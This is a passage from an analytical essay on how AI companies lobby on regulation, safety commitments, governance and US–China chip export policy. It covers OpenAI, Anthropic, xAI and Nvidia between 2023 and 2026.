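Altman did not tell Cruz that he had once proposed tests that a model must pass before release, which are a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, though, and someone could oppose a heavy-handed process while favouring a narrow one. Altman had also changed his account of the existential stakes. He wrote in his testimony that the future depended on American-led AI built on democratic values prevailing over authoritarian AI. On that view, a licence that delays the American side looks like a danger in itself.

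Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the time. This explains both appearances better than Ng's theory does. If Altman had wanted licences to keep competitors out, he would have had little reason to give up the idea once he had more competitors. Without prior approval, no developer had to bear the cost of a licence or was kept out by a rule, but the public was exposed to any risks the tests would have caught. Regulatory capture can also mean an absence of rules, so the reversal does not show that OpenAI wasn't seeking it.

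### State transparency laws and the accusation from David Sacks

Anthropic asked for less regulation than Altman did in 2023, and it continued to ask for regulation afterward. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to make biological weapons easier to produce, or to act dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argues that a detailed law might therefore have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, whose fixed requirements could take up most of the effort and still leave out some of the biggest risks. Amodei gives the same reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic settled on transparency, meaning developers should disclose their safety procedures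 and test results and report serious incidents.

In 2025 it backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. It also opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million.

The quarrel with the White House began when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks's claim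 that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing".

A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

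The exemption is the best answer to Sacks, because the law applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was then about $7 billion a year, and not to start-ups. Unlike Altman's threshold, SB 53's depends on the size of the company, so a small developer with a very capable model is exempt until its revenue grows. The point about customers is weaker. It explains why Anthropic would protect start-ups that build on Claude, but not why it would protect start-ups that train rival models.

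Anthropic may still have gained a little, because a company that already publishes a safety policy pays less to obey such a law than a large competitor that does not. The law could have raised costs for some of the biggest developers, but it would hardly have shut any of them out. Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, and many state laws together might well hurt a start-up. His post offered no evidence that Anthropic was behind those laws.

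The dispute also carried a risk for Anthropic, which had won a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War that July. Amodei showed that he was aware of this risk in his statement, which opens by praising Vice President JD Vance and lists the areas where the company agreed with the administration before discussing the state laws.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

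Quartz reported that as late as January 2026, Amodei was asking for little more than transparency laws and chip export controls. By June he wanted binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here", and his main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

Under the proposal, qualified outside evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. A government agency could do the testing, as in aviation, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights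 against theft and report safety incidents promptly. The law would include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic would be among the first companies covered. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations.

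The rules would exempt a small laboratory that trained a huge model, but they would cover a newcomer with rich investors once it spent more than $1 billion on research, even if it had not yet sold anything. An evaluation would be a minor expense for such a company, but a delay to its first release could be serious because it would have no income from older products. A large open-source developer would face the most difficulty, as it would under Altman's licence, because the government cannot recall weights once they are published. Whether this is an unfair barrier depends on how dangerous the models are, which the charge of regulatory capture cannot settle.

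More generous exemptions for small developers also leave the public less protected from a dangerous model built by one of them. Altman acknowledged in 2023 that a smaller model can still cause great harm. He also said that any computing threshold would have to move as training methods became more efficient.

### Three proposals and an unpublished framework

By mid-July 2026 Hassabis and Altman had published proposals of their own, and Axios compared all three. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and gets its funding from them. Its pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become compulsory. Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had cited as a precedent in 2023. The forum would certify companies and countries, and those that failed to comply could lose access to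 frontier models and markets. Hassabis's proposal seems the most exposed to capture, because the industry would fund its own supervisor. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

The companies had another reason to want a law that summer, because the government was already intervening without one. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that briefly forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the administration, and released them widely only after what it called a green light from the government.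 A statute with fixed criteria would at least make such decisions easier to predict. That would be especially useful to Anthropic, because one of the president's advisers had publicly accused it of fear-mongering.

Altman, who had called prior approval disastrous in 2025, now defended government review. In September, he confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's new Astra model. He said the process was voluntary, "[b]ut we of course did it", and that he expected such reviews to become more important as models improved. The White House did not plan to publish the framework it used. The leading developers were learning what the government wanted from their own reviews, while companies outside the process could not read the standard they might later have to meet.

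## Anthropic and xAI: new developers founded on distrust of the old

Anthropic and xAI were both started by people who had helped to build OpenAI and no longer trusted it. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left and started Anthropic in 2021. According to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and Musk had both warned that AI could end civilisation, and they responded by starting new companies to build it.

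### Why a safety company would build frontier models

Anthropic's founders expected scaling to bring rapid progress, partly because of their own results. Several of them had developed scaling laws for AI in 2019, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2019 they still thought problems such as logical reasoning might slow or halt progress. They grew more confident as AI overcame some of these problems, though they acknowledged that they might be wrong.

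Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people with these fears would train large models themselves. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers cannot study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

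These are reasons for careful researchers to have access to frontier models, but they might also get that access by working with another developer's models. Anthropic built its own because it thought research alone was not enough, and that the world also needed an organisation that knew how to put new safety methods into real products quickly.

Anthropic admitted that this involved a "difficult trade-off". Research done for safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. The company therefore published little of its capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general. It also trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Holding Claude back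 is one of the better costly signals of Anthropic's commitment to safety, although nobody knew in early 2022 how much a chatbot would be worth.

Anthropic also named a condition under which nobody should build very advanced AI. In what it called a pessimistic scenario, controlling a system much smarter than people is impossible, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. It promised to act as though this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

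In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes, Matuschak found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. The essay did not discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. It also did not explain how Anthropic's work would affect other laboratories, or why they would take notice of its safety research.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described the frontier differently to investors in the same period. In April 2023, AIwire (2023) summarised documents that the news site TechCrunch had obtained, in which Anthropic sought $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Anthropic predicted that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

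In *Core views*, Anthropic describes a place at the frontier as a condition for doing useful research, while in the investor documents it describes it as a chance to win a lasting lead. Both could be true, but OpenAI's founders had feared that Google would gain a permanent lead, and Anthropic was presenting such a lead for one or a few companies as a reason to invest. On a charitable reading, only newcomers would be shut out and Anthropic meant to keep pace with OpenAI without passing it, but the word "anyone" makes that reading a little strained.

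The forecast has not come true so far, since Amodei says the leading American companies are still only months apart. xAI, now a frontier developer, was weeks old when the documents became public.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan was to have its AI help build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. He also found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. This fits poorly with a simple version of the strategic reading, in which talk of extinction exists to impress investors. But lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, and by then buyers had heard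 Amodei's warnings many times.

### From near the frontier to the front

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing the frontier as desirable.

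Some critics call this a broken promise. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* contends that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Such an impression is harder to check than a written pledge, but Anthropic did write in *Core views* that it did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress. It also justified releasing Claude there by saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

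The "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy the practices that win Anthropic recruits, helps to explain the change. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gives two other ways one company can improve the rest: competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He concedes "a real tension", in that the leading company can do more to improve the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

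This is a large concession, because the 2023 theory required Anthropic only to be close enough to the frontier to study dangerous models. If its influence also grows with its lead, there is always a reason to go further ahead, and Amodei doesn't say when the extra influence would stop being worth the extra speed. He thinks Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admits many mistakes.

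Zarkesh saw the same reasoning among employees. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind, yet is confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". If both observations are right, a leader's sincerity does not prevent a company from racing and may even encourage it.

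The recruitment part of the theory is hard to test from outside. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes Amodei saying that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it". But Fore notes that the share sale created hundreds of millionaires, so some recruits may have had reasons for choosing Anthropic that they left out of their messages.

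### The promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest limit on itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

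The promise mattered because it applied whatever competitors did. A company that will stop even when others do not is making a real sacrifice, and it has an answer to critics who call it just another company in the race. Anthropic wrote detailed rules for the lower levels and left the higher ones largely undefined.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier promise with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation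 had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026), in a post announcing the change, gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Slow governments.** Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal talks on safety had made little progress.
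- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons included "heightened competition", as Firstpost reported.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive. Amodei describes roughly this kind of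 race, in which a promise to stop would hurt Anthropic's position the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the section on competitors. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November was voluntary.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. The timing partly supports them. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy before reaching the higher levels, and OpenAI similarly dropped its promise to assist a safer rival from its 2026 principles when rivals were catching up.

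However, Anthropic could have acted more quietly by defining the missing levels so loosely that it would always pass. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it announced the change openly and took on new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The episode is consistent with Anthropic having believed its promise when it made it and later deciding that staying in the race was more important.

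### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

If Anthropic can change its promises, outsiders have to rely on whoever can overrule its leaders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and have no financial stake through the trust's share. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

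The rest of the structure favours the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them that they will generally be unable to affect any outcome. The special share has no economic value and lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

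Amodei cannot vote that share alone. Most of the founders must agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, it follows the public's votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which weakens the idea that money motivates them but doesn't reduce their control. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

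Day-to-day decisions about danger also rest largely with management. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, the chief executive and an internal safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the trust only if a major part of their case is that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway. An outside check makes sense there, since a company can use the "better us than them" argument to excuse almost anything. The arrangement shields Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, but it offers less protection if the founders themselves are wrong.

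### Musk signs a pause letter and starts a company

In March 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Contrary Research quotes its warning that developers were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. Musk signed the letter, though he had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before it appeared. He did not announce the company until July.

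The pause would not have hurt xAI, which had no model to train beyond GPT-4, and would have given it six months to hire staff and buy chips while OpenAI paused. Musk's signature is therefore weak evidence of whether he believed the letter. But he had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" years earlier, and had paid for much of OpenAI's early work out of fear of Google. He had also fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

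Musk's first public case for xAI was about the character of its AI. In a television interview in April 2023, he complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct and proposed a "truth-seeking" alternative. He reasoned that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. This is a version of the claim that "we" would build AI more safely, but it rests on a guess about how a curious machine would behave, whereas Anthropic had at least described a research programme.

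By June 2025 Musk had largely stopped claiming that xAI would make AI safer. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that opposes building superintelligence, quotes him as saying that he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real, but then realised that it was happening with or without him. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. This reasoning keeps the "better us than them" argument's premise that somebody will build AI anyway, but drops its premise that it matters who does.

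In February 2026, Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX. He justified the merger mainly as a way to keep scaling, arguing that data centres on Earth would run short of electricity and that AI companies would eventually need to put their computers in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion, and SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public in June. Musk's AI company now had one of the largest sources of capital in the AI race, three years after he signed a letter against letting that race get out of control.

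### Each new guardian adds a competitor

OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI. Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI to put safety first, and Musk came to distrust both OpenAI and Google. Ilya Sutskever, who had warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017, later left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each time, the older developer kept developing AI, and the new one also needed chips, researchers and investors.

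The new developers have faced complaints like those their founders made about older ones. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", Huamani reports. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei described the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

Whether this pattern is bad depends partly on which danger one fears. People who mainly fear that one person will control AGI should welcome several strong developers, since that was the reason for founding OpenAI, while people who mainly fear an accident should worry, because every extra competitor leaves the others less time to be careful. A newcomer's effect on the overall danger also depends on what its founders would have done otherwise. If Anthropic's seven founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made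 OpenAI faster.

### Safety practices that spread

The best defence of Anthropic's strategy is that some of its practices spread. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 scaling policy. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because the British government had also asked leading developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. But Anthropic's policy came first, and the later ones shared its basic idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities.

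Legislators then made such written frameworks compulsory for large developers through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European AI Act. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for these rules. This is the strongest example, because the laws bind companies that would never have followed Anthropic voluntarily and remain in force if Anthropic changes its mind.

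The policy also changed Anthropic's own products. To meet the policy's third safety level, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025, and some other companies have since added similar filters for biological weapons. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but thinks Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

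The duty to write and publish a plan spread most widely. Publishing a plan is useful, but it demands much less of a company than stopping does, and even Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. Companies can also imitate each other in weakening commitments. After the February revision, Mowshowitz reported critics asking why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

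## The contest with China as a reason for chips, data and exemptions

Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of other American companies, but when AI leaders speak to the government, the dangerous rival they warn about is usually China. They argue that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads could come to dominate everyone else. OpenAI has used this premise to ask for data centres, training data and relief from state laws. Anthropic has used it to ask the government to let fewer American chips reach China, while Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, has used it to ask for permission to sell more of them there.

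### Altman's two futures

In July 2024 Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* about who would control the future of AI. He described one world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. If those governments took the lead, he expected them to make foreign companies hand over user data, and to develop new cyberweapons and ways of spying. He cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

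Altman then made four requests. He wanted government and industry to work together to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He also wanted them to build far more data centres and power plants through public-private partnerships, because "infrastructure is destiny". He asked the US government to clarify its rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips and data companies may keep in data centres abroad. He said the world needed new bodies to set norms for AI, which would require continuing dialogue with China.

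The infrastructure request was the most valuable to OpenAI, which cannot keep scaling without data centres and electricity. The last request fits poorly with "no third option", since an agreement that included China would be a third option. Altman also did not mention that democracies could lead while a few companies held most of the power, although a similar fear about Google had led OpenAI's founders to start the company. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes a "general undertone" in Altman's article that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

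### Copyright and electricity as national security

OpenAI made more detailed requests on 13 March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, signed the submission. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently released R1, a model that anyone could download. Lehane (2025) considered R1 at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing".

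The boldest request concerned copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of protected works without permission. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and authors and publishers had sued OpenAI over this. Lehane argued that training is fair use because a model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them for the public. He added that Chinese developers would use the same works regardless of the law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

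The point about China would hold even if the legal argument were wrong, so it is useful to a company that might lose in court. But it only supports access to the works, and OpenAI wanted access without payment. Congress could let developers train on every published book and require them to pay authors at a fixed rate. American companies would then have the same data as Chinese ones, though only the American companies would have to pay for it.

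Lehane also asked for tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. He wanted quicker security clearances, and he wanted data centres to get faster permits and priority access to turbines and transformers. He proposed a strict ban on exports to China and its close partners, and no limits on computing power for countries that committed to "democratic AI". These export rules would have protected the American lead and enlarged OpenAI's market.

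In October Lehane sent the White House a second submission, about an "electron gap" with China, a phrase that recalls the "missile gap" of the Cold War. According to Lehane (2025), China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, tax credits that would cover AI data centres, and grants and loans for manufacturers. Anthropic also counts cheap and plentiful energy among China's strengths, but thinks Chinese developers are short of chips. If Anthropic is right, more power stations will not help those developers much for now, and the electricity shortage matters mainly because it limits American companies such as OpenAI.

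### Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. When DeepSeek came close to American models at a lower cost in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% and many people concluded that the restrictions had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had become "even more existentially important".

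He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be weaker than American models developed about a year earlier, with a gap equivalent to roughly a factor of two in training cost. A company that kept up with the trend could therefore have trained V3 for about an eighth of what those models had cost. By this reasoning, DeepSeek had done good engineering but had not changed the economics of AI.

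Amodei also argued that developers spend such savings on still larger models. He expected AI that surpasses nearly all humans at nearly everything to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the American lead might last because AI can help to build better AI. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and he wanted them to cover the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell there.

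He was not very worried about smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion, some of which seemed to have been smuggled. He thought traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems have spread around the world. Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to access chips they cannot legally import, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses fraudulent accounts to collect another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Amodei repeated the requests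 on chips and distillation that July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Anthropic would gain from these policies. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, and a law against distillation would protect Claude from low-cost imitations. But Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic had given up significant short-term revenue by restricting sales to Chinese-controlled companies.

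### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shares this premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. In April he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

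On this view, Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and write their software for Huawei's chips. Huawei can then spend the income on better chips and sell those abroad. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by Brookings, a think tank that does not sell chips, makes a related argument. It warns that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers are learning to do more with less computing power, and that broad controls cost American companies sales.

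Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls began. It also points out that researchers need computing power to discover more efficient methods, so a chip shortage slows those discoveries too.

Nvidia got what it wanted for a time. President Trump announced in December 2025 that it could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) said the decision reflected Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president. In January, the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began reviewing licence applications case by case under the policy announced in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

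Then Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October and stopped shipping them in November, without saying why. The import restrictions complicate Huang's argument, because selling chips can keep China dependent only if its government allows its companies to buy them.

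Huang has also contradicted his earlier assurances about chip smuggling. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he once said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) quotes him as saying at the December hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

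### State laws and Leading the Future

OpenAI's March 2025 submission also asked for relief from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and warned that such laws would benefit China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that developers who chose to work with a federal office on testing and security would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He wanted people to have access to AGI, protected from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

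Competition with China is a weak reason to grant this request. Fifty conflicting state laws might slow American companies down, but a single federal law would solve that problem, whereas Lehane was offering a voluntary scheme. A transparency law like California's SB 53 could hardly make them lose a lead measured in months. It is also odd to argue that democracies should write the rules for AI while objecting to rules written by elected state legislatures.

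In August 2025, a month after the Senate refused to block state AI laws, opponents of state regulation launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Lehane had discussed the idea beforehand with the head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund raised more than $140 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Brockman has said his political spending serves OpenAI's mission.

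By late October 2026 the fund had spent about $27 million on primaries and $7 million on general elections. It spent by far the most, $8.2 million, against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

In May 2026, *Wired* reported that a linked non-profit, Build American AI, was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected the non-profit to a set of fake accounts. One posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence to stop the technology. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. These campaigns are the clearest evidence in this episode that the China argument was strategic, though the donors may well fear China too. The campaigns' backers chose the theme for its effect on voters and, if the Midas Project is right,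 also created a fake opponent.

| Speaker | Request | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data centres and power, free use of copyrighted works, relief from state laws | Cheaper scaling, help against copyright suits, fewer rules |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | Weaker Chinese competitors, protection from imitators |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell chips to China | Chip sales |
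| Leading the Future | An end to separate state AI laws | Lower costs for companies its donors own or run |

### Which requests succeeded

US chip policy moved away from what Anthropic wanted before moving toward it. Less than a year after Amodei asked for a ban on the H20, the government agreed to license the stronger H200. But in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to American chips, which Anthropic had asked for six months earlier. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries.

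According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although most sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves for the rule, because the law firm notes that it came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of close scrutiny from Congress.

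OpenAI's results were mixed. In his October submission, Lehane welcomed the Energy Department's steps to speed up grid connections for data centres. The White House could only support OpenAI's copyright request, not grant it, because judges decide what counts as fair use unless Congress changes the law. Relief from state laws also needed an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel those laws by order.

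### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the available estimates of the American lead come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. In January 2025 Amodei said DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. That autumn Amodei estimated that the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. These rough figures suggest that the gap barely changed in almost two years, which counts against Lehane's warning that the lead was narrowing and gives little support to Amodei's hope that controls would produce a commanding one.

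Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on American chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that predicted Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of computing power is a main constraint, and have blamed export controls for it. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These statements are more credible than Anthropic's own, because the executives gain nothing by telling Washington that its policy works.

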